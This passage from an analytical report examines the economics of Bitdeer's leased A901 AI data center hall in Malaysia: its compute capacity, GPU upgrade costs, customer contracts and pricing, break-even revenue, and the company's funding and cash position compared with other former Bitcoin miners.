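The run would take 33 days at 25% of the rated speed and 18 days at 45%. If Nvidia's label is right after all, it would take 12 days at 35%. Bitdeer's current 4,328 GPUs would need about five months even if they were all GB300s in the same hall. Many are older, so the real time would be longer.

A901 could therefore train a model on the scale of most of 2026's Claude models in about a month, which helps explain why governments care who rents such a hall. But the calculation assumes that one customer takes the whole building and that Bitdeer connects every rack with a network fast enough for a single job. An AI developer also uses a lot of computing for experiments, failed runs and serving its users, none of which the 23 days include. And Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms,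 which a customer would not get by renting the hall.

Customers may instead use A901 mainly for inference, which means running finished models to answer requests. Nvidia advertises a 50-fold increase in output over Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, by multiplying a tenfold gain in the speed each user sees by a fivefold gain in text produced per megawatt. Only the second gain would increase the total text Bitdeer could produce from a fixed 67 MW. A hall full of GB300s would therefore generate about five times as much text as Hopper chips using the same power, though this is Nvidia's projection for one model, DeepSeek-R1.

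### Next to the largest sites

Although A901 is a large project for Bitdeer, it is small by industry standards. The largest AI campuses now need a gigawatt or more, and a gigawatt of IT load would fill about fifteen halls the size of A901. All 333.5 MW of AI cloud capacity that Bitdeer had secured by the end of October would supply a third of a one-gigawatt campus.

Power alone is a poor basis for comparing sites with different chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI compared computing capacity instead. It estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 has about a gigawatt of computers as efficient as the GB300, A901 would also have about 7% of its capacity, or less if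 Colossus 2 is larger. So a full A901 might roughly match one of the biggest sites in China, though this rests on a guess about Colossus 2 and would reflect China's shortage of good chips more than anything about Bitdeer.

A901 could be a useful addition for a customer that trains the very largest models, but not its main site. It better suits a mid-sized developer, or a large one that needs more inference capacity in Southeast Asia.

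### Ten years in a hall built for one rack

The GB300 will not be new when A901 opens. Tom's Hardware reported its first deployment, at the cloud company CoreWeave, in July 2025, well over a year before Bitdeer's first deliveries at A901. The generations change quickly in Bitdeer's own plans, from GB200 racks in January 2026 to GB300s in 2027 and Vera Rubin at A103 in 2028. In March 2026 Bitdeer was already converting Tydal mainly for Vera Rubin.

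Bitdeer could therefore face demand for Vera Rubin at A901 almost from the start. Nvidia kept the new rack similar in shape to the old one, so the cabinets should fit on the floor, but supplying enough power to each position is harder. Published estimates for a Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs range from roughly 190 to 230 kW, against about 140 kW for the GB300. With another 10% for networking and storage, A901's 67 MW would support between 264 and 320 Vera Rubin racks, compared with 435 GB300 racks on the same basis.

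The site would need no more electricity, and the outdoor cooling equipment could stay the same size. Indoors, each rack position would need heavier cables and breakers, and at 230 kW its coolant flow would have to rise from a little over 2 liters per second to almost 4. That may require wider pipes and larger pumps and heat exchangers. The operator would also have to rearrange the rows, because the same power would supply fewer racks and leave some positions unused. A designer could have allowed for this by oversizing the pipes and cables, which costs much less than replacing them later. Bitdeer hasn't said whether A901's operator did so.

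Bitdeer also has not said who would pay to change the cables and pipes. The operator owns them, but Bitdeer, as the tenant, is the one that wants them changed. Bitdeer might still owe its usual fee while contractors worked and the hall brought in no revenue. It could avoid the disruption by keeping the GB300s longer and charging less for them, but that would make it harder to recover their cost.

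If customers sign for five years, as at A102, the natural time to replace the racks is 2032, when Vera Rubin will also be old. In March 2025 Nvidia announced a future rack that would draw 600 kW, more than three times what A201's designers allowed for each position. A901 has enough electricity for about 100 of these racks, but the operator would have to rebuild most of the hall's interior to power them, and Bitdeer's lease would already be half over.

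## How much of the capacity has customers

When Bitdeer signed for A901 in October 2026, customers had committed to about a tenth of the company's 273.5 MW of secured capacity. None of the committed capacity was at A901, and Bitdeer does not appear to have announced a customer there or at A202 since. Whether it can afford to refit A901 in the 2030s depends largely on how well it sells the first set of racks.

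### From talks to revenue

Bitdeer's pipeline is management's estimate of the value of unsigned AI cloud deals still under discussion. It is the largest sales figure Bitdeer publishes for this business and the furthest from becoming cash. Bitdeer doesn't explain how serious talks must be before it counts them. In August Bitdeer put the pipeline above $2 billion. The Datatech Times reported more than $7 billion in mid-September, and by October Bitdeer's figure was above $10 billion.

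A deal leaves the pipeline when the customer signs an offtake commitment, a promise to buy computing from a particular site for a set number of years. The term comes from industries such as mining and energy, where developers often sell a project's output before building it because lenders want to see a buyer. Some offtake contracts require the buyer to pay even for output it doesn't take, which would matter a great deal if a customer's needs shrank before the contract ended. Bitdeer hasn't disclosed whether its contracts include this requirement.

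The backlog is the revenue Bitdeer expects from signed customer contracts but has not yet earned. It grew from $0.9 billion in August to about $2.9 billion at the end of September. Bitdeer first gave the higher figure on September 29, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer’s September Bitcoin Output Rises 200% From Year Earlier* (2026), and repeated it in the October operating update and the November results. US accounting standards don't define backlog, so the figure depends on Bitdeer's own estimates. EconoTimes reported that Bitdeer cautioned in November that the backlog may not indicate future revenue. The data centers still need power, Bitdeer has to deploy the GPUs, and the customers have to keep their commitments.

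The run rate is the annualized revenue from current GPU orders. It was about $86 million at the end of both August and September. Bitdeer's AI cloud revenue was $20.4 million in the third quarter, or about $81 million a year, so the run rate seems to be a fair measure of the current business.

The backlog and the pipeline cover several years of revenue, so comparing them directly with the one-year run rate exaggerates the difference. The table shows them all as yearly figures.

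| Measure | Stage of the sale | Amount | Approximate yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, October | Under discussion | Over $10 billion | $2 billion, if the deals run for five years |
| Backlog, end of September | Signed but not earned | $2.9 billion | $500 million from A102 and A201, once both are running |
| Run rate, end of September | Current orders | $86 million | $86 million |
| Third-quarter revenue | Earned | $20.4 million | $81 million |

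Signed contracts should bring in nearly six times as much each year as current orders do, and the deals under discussion would bring in four times as much again.

Bitdeer's utilization rate rose from 92% in August to 95% in September. The rate includes internal orders, as EconoTimes explained, so customers may have been renting less than 95% of the GPUs. A GPU that Bitdeer reserves for its own engineers, for example, raises the rate but earns no revenue. Bitdeer tracks outside subscriptions separately.

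September's increase of three percentage points may be an example. With 4,328 GPUs deployed, that is about 130 GPUs. At the fleet's average price, they would have added nearly $3 million to the run rate, but the run rate stayed at about $86 million. The new orders were probably internal or priced very low, unless other customers started paying less at the same time.

### The two sites with customers

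Bitdeer sold A102 in two parts. It announced the $400 million contract for the first half on August 19 and described the customer as "of high credit quality." Twelve days later, Bitdeer (2026) announced that it had sold the rest and expected more than $800 million from the whole site over five years. It did not describe the buyer or buyers of the rest, or their credit.

The two halves therefore brought in about the same amount, which helps to show what Bitdeer sold. Bitdeer says A102 can also offer data hosting, in which customers may bring their own computers. But at the price Volta pays for colocation at Tydal, half of A102 would earn less than $60 million in five years, so neither half can be mostly hosting of that kind.

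On September 29 Bitdeer said that customers had committed to more than 70% of the planned capacity at A201, the 21.7 MW leased hall in Johor Bahru, and that it expected more than $1.7 billion from them over five years. Bitdeer aims to have the site fully equipped and running in April 2027.

These contracts imply quite different prices. If the commitments at A201 cover exactly 70% of the hall, or 15.2 MW, that site should earn about $22 million per megawatt a year, a third more than A102's $17 million. The price would be lower if the commitments cover more of the hall, but they would have to cover 93% to match A102's price, and Bitdeer would be unlikely to describe 93% as "more than 70%". So Bitdeer either got a better price at A201 or sold customers there something in addition to bare GPUs, such as storage or technical support.

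A102 and A201 together account for about $2.5 billion of the $2.9 billion backlog, or 86%. Bitdeer had not started serving customers from either site by the end of September, so its caution about power, GPUs and customers applies to most of the backlog.

The rest of the backlog is harder to trace. August's $0.9 billion consisted of at least $800 million from A102 and perhaps $100 million from the existing fleet, a little over a year of revenue at the current run rate. Adding A201's $1.7 billion gives $2.6 billion, about $300 million less than the September total Bitdeer reported. Rounding could account for some of the gap. It would shrink to $100 million if the August backlog was really $0.95 billion, A201's contracts were worth $1.8 billion and the September total was $2.85 billion, but that requires all three figures to have been rounded in the direction that widens the gap.

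Longer contracts for the existing GPUs could explain the $300 million gap. If current customers extended their orders by an average of three and a half years, the backlog would grow by that amount without changing the run rate, which did stay the same. Alternatively, Bitdeer may have signed a small contract for another site. At A102's price, $300 million over five years would buy about 3.6 MW, which would barely change the share of capacity with customers. Bitdeer's published totals don't show which explanation is right.

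### The price of a GPU-hour

Cloud providers usually quote prices per GPU-hour. Converting Bitdeer's contracts to this unit requires a GPU count for each site. Bitdeer plans 128 racks of 72 GPUs each for A201, so 70% of the hall is about 6,450 GPUs. It hasn't given a count for A102, but at A201's power per rack the site would hold 56 racks, or 4,032 GPUs. Nvidia's design groups racks in blocks of eight, and 56 racks would fill exactly seven blocks, which makes the estimate more plausible.

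There are 8,760 hours in a year. Assuming that customers pay for every GPU in every hour, and that all the revenue is for GPU time, the price at A102 is:

$160 million ÷ (4,032 × 8,760) ≈ $4.50 per GPU-hour.

The same calculation gives about $6.00 for A201. Tighter packing at A102, with 154 kW per rack instead of 170 kW, would lower its price to about $4.10. Any payments for storage or support would lower the price of the GPUs themselves at both sites. Prepayments would raise the effective price, because a dollar paid before service starts is worth more to Bitdeer than a dollar paid in 2031.

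The existing fleet earns much less, about $2.30 per GPU-hour when the $86 million run rate is spread over all 4,328 GPUs, or $2.40 counting only the GPUs that orders cover. Outside customers must be paying more than that if internal orders take up much of the fleet, but Bitdeer doesn't publish how much they use.

Better chips probably explain much of the difference. Bitdeer's fleet includes H100s, which Nvidia rates at about 2 petaflops each in the FP8 format without sparsity. A GB300 GPU reaches 5 petaflops on the cautious rating used above for training. At $4.50, a customer gets two and a half times the speed of an H100 for about twice the fleet's average price, which might reasonably count as a slight discount. At $6.00, the price per calculation is about the same as for an H100 at $2.30. This comparison is rough because real workloads don't follow the ratings exactly and the fleet also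 contains chips newer than the H100.

The fleet's average is also a reason for caution about the later years of A901's term, when any GB300s still there will be older than Bitdeer's H100s are now.

Bitdeer's prices are harder to compare with those of other companies, because advertised hourly prices are mostly for small, short rentals, while buyers of whole halls negotiate privately. One large public contract is close to what Bitdeer is selling. In November 2025 IREN, another Bitcoin miner that has moved into AI, announced a five-year, $9.7 billion agreement to supply Microsoft with computing on GB300s from 200 MW of IT load in Texas.

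| | Revenue per year | GPUs | Per MW per year | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdeer's existing fleet | $86 million | 4,328 | Unknown | $2.30 |
| IREN for Microsoft | $1.94 billion | About 84,900 | $9.7 million | $2.60 |
| A102 | $160 million | About 4,030 | $17 million | $4.50 |
| A201, sold part | $340 million | About 6,450 | $22 million | $6.00 |

The GPU counts for IREN and A102 are based on the assumption that their racks use as much power as A201's. IREN's price per megawatt, which doesn't depend on that assumption, is a little over half of A102's and less than half of A201's.

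Microsoft was buying more than twenty times A102's capacity and is one of the safest customers in the world, so it could demand a low price. Rental prices may also have risen between November 2025 and August 2026. Bitdeer's customers may have paid extra for an early delivery date, or had fewer alternatives, perhaps because of their size, credit or location. The size of the premium doesn't show which of these mattered most. One contract's price is a poor guide to the next, since a full A901 would earn about $650 million a year at IREN's price and about $1.5 billion at A201's.

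### A tenth of the capacity

By the time Bitdeer signed for A901, it had sold all 9.5 MW at A102 and about 15.2 MW at A201. If the 2 MW already running in Cyberjaya was also fully sold, Bitdeer had customers for about 26.7 MW, or just under 10% of the 273.5 MW.

| 2026 | Event | Secured, MW | With customers, MW | Share with customers | Without customers, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 19 | First half of A102 sold | 141.4 | 6.8 | 5% | 135 |
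| August 31 | Rest of A102 sold | 141.4 | 11.5 | 8% | 130 |
| Mid-September | A202 secured | 206.5 | 11.5 | 6% | 195 |
| September 29 | Most of A201 sold | 206.5 | 26.7 | 13% | 180 |
| October | A901 secured | 273.5 | 26.7 | 10% | 247 |
| Four days later | A103 secured | 333.5 | 26.7 | 8% | 307 |

In six weeks, Bitdeer quadrupled the capacity it had sold, a considerable achievement for a business with revenue of about $20 million a quarter. It still ended October with more than twice as much unsold capacity as in August, because it signed for new halls much faster than it found customers for them.

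Treating the 2 MW in Cyberjaya as the whole existing business is a simplification. The site list in Bitdeer's second-quarter results shows Cyberjaya running AI cloud, but 2 MW divided among 4,328 GPUs is about 460 watts each, and an H100 alone can draw 700. Most of the GPUs must be elsewhere, probably in space that other companies run and that Bitdeer leaves off its site list. If the secured total also excludes that space, those GPUs don't affect the 10%.

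Customers have committed to about 56 racks' worth of capacity at A102 and 90 at A201, or 146 in all. In October Bitdeer said it had procured more than 100 racks. That is consistent with its policy of buying GPUs only against signed contracts, and it suggests that Bitdeer had not yet bought racks for A901. The company would therefore not be left with thousands of idle GPUs if A901 went unsold.

The pipeline is much larger than the backlog but too small to fill the rest of Bitdeer's capacity. In August Michael Potter, the chief financial officer, equated the $2 billion pipeline with about 24.5 MW. At that ratio, a $10 billion pipeline is about 122 MW. If every customer then in talks had signed, Bitdeer would have filled half of the 247 MW that was unsold when it took on A901, or 40% of the 307 MW unsold after A103. At A201's higher price, $10 billion would cover only about 89 MW.

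Five-year contracts for all of A901's 67 MW at A102's price would be worth about $5.6 billion, more than half the total value of the contracts Bitdeer was discussing.

### The evidence on demand

Bitdeer is expanding on the assumption that customers want more AI computing than providers can supply. Its best evidence is its own sales. It sold the second half of A102 within 12 days of announcing the first, then most of a larger hall within another month, before either site was in service. The price per megawatt also rose between the two sites. A provider struggling to fill its halls would normally have to cut its prices.

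Bitdeer's pipeline also has a good but short record. In the six weeks after Potter put it at $2 billion, Bitdeer signed contracts worth about $2.1 billion, counting the second half of A102 and the sale at A201. Some of those customers may have entered talks after August 19, but Bitdeer signed so much so quickly that it probably wasn't inflating the figure much.

Large buyers were willing to reserve capacity from former Bitcoin miners well ahead of time. Microsoft committed to five years of computing at IREN's Texas site before IREN had finished the installation, and a leading AI lab is the end customer for 121 MW of Bitdeer's own space at Tydal.

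The sales at A102 and A201 may not show that Bitdeer can fill A901. Bitdeer sold that capacity in pieces of roughly 5 to 15 MW, and A901's 67 MW is nearly three times the total. There may be only a handful of customers for 50 MW, even if there are plenty for 5 MW. Bitdeer could divide A901 among a dozen smaller customers, but would then have to negotiate a dozen contracts and run a more complicated hall. A single large customer would be simpler to serve but would probably expect a price closer to Microsoft's.

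The customers' anonymity is a bigger problem. The value of a five-year commitment depends on whether the customer can keep paying for all five years. Microsoft could honor its contract with IREN even if its AI business went badly, whereas a young AI company might depend on raising new money every year. Bitdeer describes only one customer as "of high credit quality", without giving a credit rating, and that customer accounts for about $400 million, or 14% of the backlog. Confidentiality is normal in this business, and the customers may all be creditworthy. But they may also include weak companies that agreed to high prices because stronger providers had turned them away. Investors can't tell which is true, since prices could be high in either case.

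Some of the customers may also be resellers who plan to rent the computing out again. A Bitdeer contract with a reseller would show that the reseller expects demand, which is weaker evidence than a contract with a company that will use the chips itself. Bitdeer is in the same position at A901, where it has signed for ten years of space because it expects others to want it. The operator of A901 could truthfully report that it had sold all 67 MW, whether or not Bitdeer had found customers.

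Pipelines have a similar weakness, because a customer can negotiate with several providers at once. If a developer that needs 20 MW approaches five companies, each can add 20 MW to its pipeline, and together they will report 100 MW of demand even though four of them will lose the deal. Bitdeer's pipeline grew fivefold between August and October, and some of that growth may come from the company having leased more halls. With A202 and A901, it can discuss a 50 MW contract, which a company with only 9.5 MW to sell can't do.

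Timing will also matter. A customer that wanted GB300s in early 2027 had few options by the autumn of 2026, and may have paid A201's high price mainly to get them by that date. A901 will open only slightly later, but A103 won't have power until 2028. By then competitors will have opened their own halls, so Bitdeer would be selling the last of its capacity in a more competitive market.

At the pace of sales so far, Bitdeer would just about fill its capacity on schedule. Between August 19 and September 29 it announced contracts for about 24.7 MW, or 0.6 MW a day. At that rate it would fill A901 in about 16 weeks and all 307 MW of unsold capacity in about 17 months, close to the end of its target period in the first quarter of 2028. This estimate is generous, because it counts from the first announcement and leaves out the months of negotiation before it.

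The lack of a customer at A901 is not yet a bad sign, judging by Bitdeer's earlier sites. Bitdeer announced the first contract for A102 four to eight months before it expected service to start, and the A201 contracts about six months before the planned opening. Deliveries at A901 should finish in the second quarter of 2027, after which Bitdeer will need time to install and test the racks. A similar lead time would put the first A901 contracts between late 2026 and early 2027. If Bitdeer has not announced one when the operator hands over the last hall, it will be well behind that schedule.

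## How the GPUs are to be paid for

Bitdeer can't easily equip A901 without customers, because it plans to buy the GPUs largely with money from customers and lenders. In August it listed three sources of funding for its 350 MW target: customer prepayments, operating cash flow, and "financing secured against contracted cash flows," meaning loans backed by signed customer contracts.

According to Bitdeer's statements, taken together, customers sign before the company buys GPUs for them. Their prepayments cover more than half of the capital expenditure, which in this deal is mostly the price of the racks. Lenders advance the rest because the contracts assure them of repayment. By the company's account, the contracts bring in more than it costs to provide the computing, so Bitdeer repays the loans and keeps a profit.

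The argument applies to the GPUs but not to the building. Bitdeer will have to pay the fees at A901 from its own funds until a customer signs.

### Customers' money

So far Bitdeer has mostly waited for customers to sign before buying racks. The 100-odd racks it had procured by October were for A201. If customers had taken about 80% of that hall, which is consistent with the figure of "more than 70%", Bitdeer had a buyer for each of the first 100 racks. If they had taken only 70%, it had bought ten or more racks ahead of sales, which is a small risk by industry standards.

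A prepayment is money the customer pays before Bitdeer provides the service. Bitdeer spends it on GPUs and records it as a liability. After service starts, Bitdeer counts part of the prepayment as revenue each month, and the customer normally pays that much less in cash.

Bitdeer says only that it "seeks to structure" its contracts so that prepayments "are expected to cover" more than half of the spending. The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer AI Secures $800 Million in Offtake Commitments for Malaysia Data Center* describes the same intention for all of A102. Neither Bitdeer nor the article states how much A102's customers agreed to prepay or whether they have paid it.

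The amount Bitdeer is asking for depends on the cost of the racks, which it hasn't published. IREN, the former Bitcoin miner that supplies Microsoft, announced in November 2025 that it would pay Dell about $5.8 billion for the GPUs and related equipment. Spread over 200 MW, that is $29 million per megawatt, or about $4.9 million per rack at A201's power per rack. The calculations below assume $5 million per rack, including its share of the network and storage. Prices may have changed since IREN's order, and Bitdeer may pay more because it is a smaller buyer.

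At $5 million each, A102's estimated 56 racks would cost $280 million. A prepayment of half that, $140 million, would be about 17% of the $800 million that Bitdeer expects from the site. Microsoft agreed to prepay 20% of its contract with IREN, so Bitdeer is asking for a fairly normal share of the contract's value. The prepayment covers more of the equipment cost than Microsoft's did (half instead of a third) because Bitdeer's customers are paying much higher prices.

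Bitdeer's prepayment policy will get harder to apply if prices fall. At the price Microsoft pays, a customer would have to prepay 30% of the contract's value, or 18 months' payments, to cover half the cost of the racks.

A customer that prepays also becomes Bitdeer's creditor. If A901 opened so late that the customer could cancel, Bitdeer might have to refund money it had already spent on racks. A careful customer would therefore want a claim on the racks as security, but so would the lender, and only one of them can have the first claim. Bitdeer hasn't said how it would resolve this conflict.

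Prepayments offer some reassurance about Bitdeer's anonymous customers, because a company that can pay 17% of a five-year contract in advance has some money and a good reason not to abandon the contract. Bitdeer still has to collect the other 83% over the following five years.

### The break-even price at A901

Lenders already make loans of the kind Bitdeer wants. In July 2025 CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud that also began as a cryptocurrency miner, borrowed $2.6 billion to buy equipment for its contract with OpenAI. It agreed to pay four percentage points over the benchmark rate, or a little more than 8% at the time. Bitdeer is smaller and its customers are less well known, so 10% is a reasonable guess for the interest rate on its loans.

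The table shows Bitdeer's estimated yearly costs for a full A901, based on the estimate of 395 racks and assuming that customers prepay half the price of the racks. Depreciation spreads the price of the equipment over the years Bitdeer expects to use it, assumed here to be five to match the customer contracts at A102.

| Yearly cost | Assumption | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 395 racks at $5 million each, over five years | 395 |
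| Facility fee | Same rate per megawatt as Tydal | 160 |
| Interest | $990 million at 10%, repaid in equal payments over five years | 63 |
| Electricity | 70 MW on average, including cooling, at $100 per megawatt-hour | 61 |
| Staff, repairs and software | 2% of the equipment's price | 40 |
| **Total** | | **719** |

Bitdeer would therefore need revenue of about $720 million a year to break even at A901. That is $10.7 million per megawatt, or $2.90 per GPU-hour if customers pay for every GPU all the time.

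The rack price matters most among these assumptions. Each extra $1 million per rack raises the break-even revenue by about $100 million a year. If the operator charges 40% less than the Tydal rate, the break-even revenue falls to about $655 million. Without any prepayments, Bitdeer would have to borrow twice as much, but the break-even revenue would rise only to about $780 million. Prepayments therefore make a modest difference to Bitdeer's profit, and matter more because Bitdeer would otherwise have to find lenders for $2 billion.

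The next table shows how A901 would do at three prices that customers have recently agreed to pay. The last column assumes that service starts six months late, but Bitdeer pays the facility fee from the planned date and the customer contracts still end on their original dates.

| Price per MW per year | Revenue in a full year | Average yearly result, on time | Average yearly result, six months late |
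|---|---|---|---|
| $9.7 million, as IREN charges Microsoft | $650 million | $70 million loss | $125 million loss |
| $17 million, as at A102 | $1,130 million | $410 million profit | $310 million profit |
| $22 million, as at A201 | $1,500 million | $780 million profit | $640 million profit |

A901 would be very profitable at the prices Bitdeer got this summer but would lose money at the price Microsoft pays IREN. Getting Microsoft's price instead of A102's would cost Bitdeer $480 million a year, nearly five times as much as starting six months late. IREN can afford the lower price partly because it owns its building in Texas and pays no rent.

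The delay would cost Bitdeer less if the contracts ran for five years from the start of service, because it would collect the same revenue later. Bitdeer would still pay about $80 million in fees and $50 million in interest during the six-month delay. If the operator caused the delay, Bitdeer would probably owe only the interest.

Lenders would also care mostly about the price. At A102's price, after subtracting running costs and revenue that customers had already prepaid, each megawatt would leave about $10 million a year to repay its $14.7 million loan. Bitdeer could repay the loan in about 20 months, so the lender would get its money back even if the customer failed in the third year. At Microsoft's price, only about $3 million a year would be left, and Bitdeer would need more than seven years to repay a loan backed by a five-year contract. A lender might accept that from Microsoft's supplier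 if the supplier had other assets to pledge, but probably not from a company with lower-priced contracts and weaker customers.

Bitdeer could make A901 look more profitable by depreciating the racks over six years, as CoreWeave does with its servers. The yearly cost would fall to about $650 million, and the loss at Microsoft's price would disappear from the accounts. But cash flow would not change, and Bitdeer would still have to find someone to rent five-year-old GPUs in the sixth year. Investors who compare profits across GPU companies should first check the depreciation period each one uses.

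### A partly sold hall

The costs above are for a full A901 hall. If Bitdeer buys racks only for the customers it has signed, a partly sold hall would be much less risky, because only the $160 million fee is fixed and the other costs depend on how many racks it buys.

At A102's price, Bitdeer would cover that fee and all its other costs by selling about 19 MW, or 28% of the hall. At A201's price, it would need to sell only 11 MW. Customers committed to about 15 MW at A201 alone, so Bitdeer has already made a sale close to the size it would need. At Microsoft's price, it wouldn't break even if it sold the whole hall.

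With no customers, A901 would cost Bitdeer $160 million a year. That is a lot for a company of its size, but much less than a hall full of idle GPUs would cost, since the GPUs would also lose value and incur interest. This is the best argument for Bitdeer's policy of leasing early and buying GPUs late. Bitdeer accepts a limited loss if demand disappears in return for a chance at several hundred million dollars a year if it doesn't.

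The limit holds only while Bitdeer follows the policy. The company might feel pressure to order racks for A901 before it has customers, since buyers who want computing quickly will prefer a provider that already has the machines. Ordering racks for the whole hall without customers would cost about $2 billion.

### Five-year customers in a ten-year building

Five-year customer contracts would cover only the first half of the estimated $1.6 billion in fees at A901. Bitdeer would owe the other $800 million from 2032 onward, with no contracted revenue to pay it.

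By the start of that second half, however, Bitdeer would have repaid the loan and finished depreciating the racks, so it would need to cover only the fee, electricity and upkeep, about $260 million a year or $1.05 per GPU-hour. Starting from A102's $4.50, the price could drop by a quarter every year for five years before Bitdeer lost money on the old machines.

If prices fell more steeply, by 30% a year, Bitdeer would renew its contracts at about $0.76 per GPU-hour and lose about $70 million a year, or about $350 million over the remaining five years. It would still keep the GPUs running, because it would lose $160 million a year if it switched them off.

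Whether Bitdeer could bear such losses depends on how much it earned beforehand. At A102's price, it would make a profit of about $2 billion in the first five years, nearly six times the losses, but this would cover them only if Bitdeer had kept the money instead of spending it on more halls. At Microsoft's price, it would make no profit in those years. The mismatch between the ten-year and five-year contracts is therefore more dangerous if Bitdeer has to accept a low price at the start.

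It is hard to predict how quickly prices will fall. Bitdeer's existing fleet, which includes H100s installed in early 2024, still earns about $2.30 per GPU-hour, so GPUs don't become worthless after two or three years. But a shortage of new GPUs can keep the price of old ones high, and nobody knows whether the shortage will last until 2032.

Bitdeer could instead buy new GPUs for A901 in 2032. It would then need another couple of billion dollars, plus the cost of refitting the hall, and would again need customers willing to prepay.

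The office company WeWork had a more extreme version of this problem. It rented buildings for long terms and sold desks by the month or the year. When demand fell, it still owed the rent, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Bitdeer's customers commit for much longer than WeWork's did, which gives it years to prepare. But its contracts at A102 and A201 end in the first half of 2032, and a five-year contract at A901 would end soon afterward. Bitdeer could therefore be renegotiating the price of about 98 MW within a single year. If the market were weak that year, it would have little other AI cloud revenue in Malaysia to rely on.

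### Bitdeer's own resources

Bitdeer needs its own money for whatever prepayments and loans don't cover, including the fees for empty halls. Judging by its accounts, it doesn't seem to have much to spare. The June figures in the table come from the company's results and The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Secures $400M Malaysia AI Contract, Targets 350 MW by 2028*. The September figures come from EconoTimes and Griffin (2026), in *Bitdeer (NASDAQ: BTDR) revenue jumps 89% but gross margin falls and net loss widens*.

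| $ million | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 228.8 | 320.7 |
| AI cloud revenue | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 31.1 | 69.6 |
| Net loss | 92.3 | 125.5 |
| Cash at the end of the quarter, including restricted cash | 496.3 | 213.7 |

Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and other items such as share-based pay and changes in the market value of certain assets and debts. Bitdeer's adjusted EBITDA more than doubled in a quarter, which supports its claim that its operations can contribute to the build-out. At the third-quarter pace, it would reach about $280 million a year. The fees for A202, A901 and A103 could total about $470 million a year at the Tydal rate, though A103's won't start until 2028.

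Bitdeer's cash fell by $283 million in three months. Another quarter like that would use up the rest, so Bitdeer is almost certainly raising money or cutting spending this autumn. It has other projects to pay for besides Malaysia, including construction at Tydal, where the tenant won't pay rent on a hall until Bitdeer delivers it.

The 100-odd racks that Bitdeer has procured would cost more than $500 million at the assumed price, over twice the cash it held at the end of September. It may have ordered them with only a deposit, or used prepayments and supplier credit. Bitdeer could not have bought the racks for A201 from its own cash, so its policy of relying on customers' money looks less like a choice.

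Mining brings in plenty of revenue but very little profit. Griffin reported that company-wide gross profit fell to $10.8 million in the third quarter, or 3.4% of revenue, from 23.4% a year earlier. Bitdeer had more than doubled its mining fleet, and its electricity and depreciation costs grew faster than its income from Bitcoin. Some of that depreciation is on machines Bitdeer has already paid for, so gross profit understates the cash that mining generates. AI cloud also lost money, with a gross loss of $2.3 million in the second quarter.

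Unlike many miners, Bitdeer has no reserve of Bitcoin to sell when it needs money. It mined and sold 265.5 Bitcoin in the last full week of October and held none, excluding customers' deposits, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Sells 265.5 Bitcoin as Weekly Mining Output Declines* (2026). In the third quarter, Bitdeer's mining revenue averaged about $72,000 per Bitcoin. A week's sales at that price would bring in about $19 million, most of which goes to running the mines.

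Bitdeer has often turned to investors instead. In November 2025 and again in February 2026, it raised hundreds of millions of dollars by selling convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. These notes usually carry lower interest than ordinary loans, but existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company if the lenders convert them.

Selling new shares would be expensive at recent prices. 24/7 Wall St. reported a third-quarter loss of $0.46 per share, which implies that Bitdeer had about 273 million shares. At the August 19 share price of $9.63, the company was worth about $2.6 billion, not much more than the racks for A901. Bitdeer would have to issue about 103 million shares at that price to raise $990 million, the half of the purchase that prepayments wouldn't cover, and its existing owners would be left with 73% of the company.

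Bitdeer therefore probably could not fill A901 without both large prepayments and loans. If customers prepaid 40% instead of 50%, the gap would be about $200 million, roughly all the cash Bitdeer had in September.

### How other miners have done it

Most Bitcoin miners that have moved into AI avoid the problem by having someone else buy the GPUs. Core Scientific has converted mining sites into data centers that it rents mainly to CoreWeave, which buys the GPUs. Like Bitdeer, Core Scientific has almost no Bitcoin left to sell. It plans to stop mining by the end of December 2026, EconoTimes reported, and it held 32 Bitcoin at the end of September after selling 3,374 in nine months.

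Hut 8, another miner, signed a 15-year, $7 billion lease in December 2025 to provide the AI cloud company Fluidstack with 245 MW in Louisiana. In its third-quarter results, Hut 8 (2026) reported securing more funding without issuing shares. A landlord with a long lease and a creditworthy tenant can usually borrow a large part of its construction costs. Hut 8's rent averages $1.9 million per megawatt a year, a fifth less than Bitdeer's at Tydal, so the stand-in fee of $160 million for A901 could well be too high.

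In February Bitdeer (2026) told investors that colocation, in which it acts as landlord, offers "superior economics" at sites with plenty of power, such as Tydal and Clarington, and needs less capital. Bitdeer is a tenant at A901, so it could earn only a thin margin by subletting the space. To make the lease worthwhile, it has to install GPUs, so each hall it leases in Malaysia commits it further to the GPU business, which needs more capital than colocation.

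IREN is a closer comparison because it buys GPUs and rents out computing. In 2025 it ordered thousands of GPUs before it had customers for all of them, a risk Bitdeer says it avoids. IREN then won the Microsoft contract, which shows that buying early can work when demand is rising. Bitdeer has been more careful about GPUs but less careful about buildings, since IREN had no landlord to pay while it looked for customers.

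### What analysts expect

Matthew Sigel of the fund manager VanEck, one of the optimists, models about $7 billion of AI cloud revenue for Bitdeer in 2028, about 80 times the current run rate.

Bitdeer could reach that figure, but only if it sold every GPU at A201's price, the highest it has yet achieved, and finished every site on time, including Wenatchee, which has no completion date. At that price, the 273.5 MW it had secured with A901 would bring in $6.1 billion if it earned revenue for all of 2028. A103 should first receive power in the first quarter of that year, so it and the last 16.5 MW of the 350 MW target might earn revenue for half the year, adding about $0.9 billion for a total of almost exactly $7 billion. On the same schedule, 2028 revenue would be $5.3 billion at A102's price and $3.0 billion at Microsoft's.

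Bitdeer would also need about $10 billion worth of racks, nearly four times the company's market value in August. If prepayments covered half, it would still have to borrow or raise $5 billion in about 18 months.

Bitdeer's shares fell by 30% in November 2025 after disappointing results, but the broker Benchmark kept its target price of $38, according to The Block's *Bitdeer stock tumbles 30% after Q3 report but analysts defend long-term outlook* (2025). Nine months later the shares were worth about a quarter of that target, even after the first A102 contract had lifted them by 7% in a day. Benchmark may yet be right about Bitdeer's business, but shareholders who waited have so far lost money while Bitdeer kept spending.

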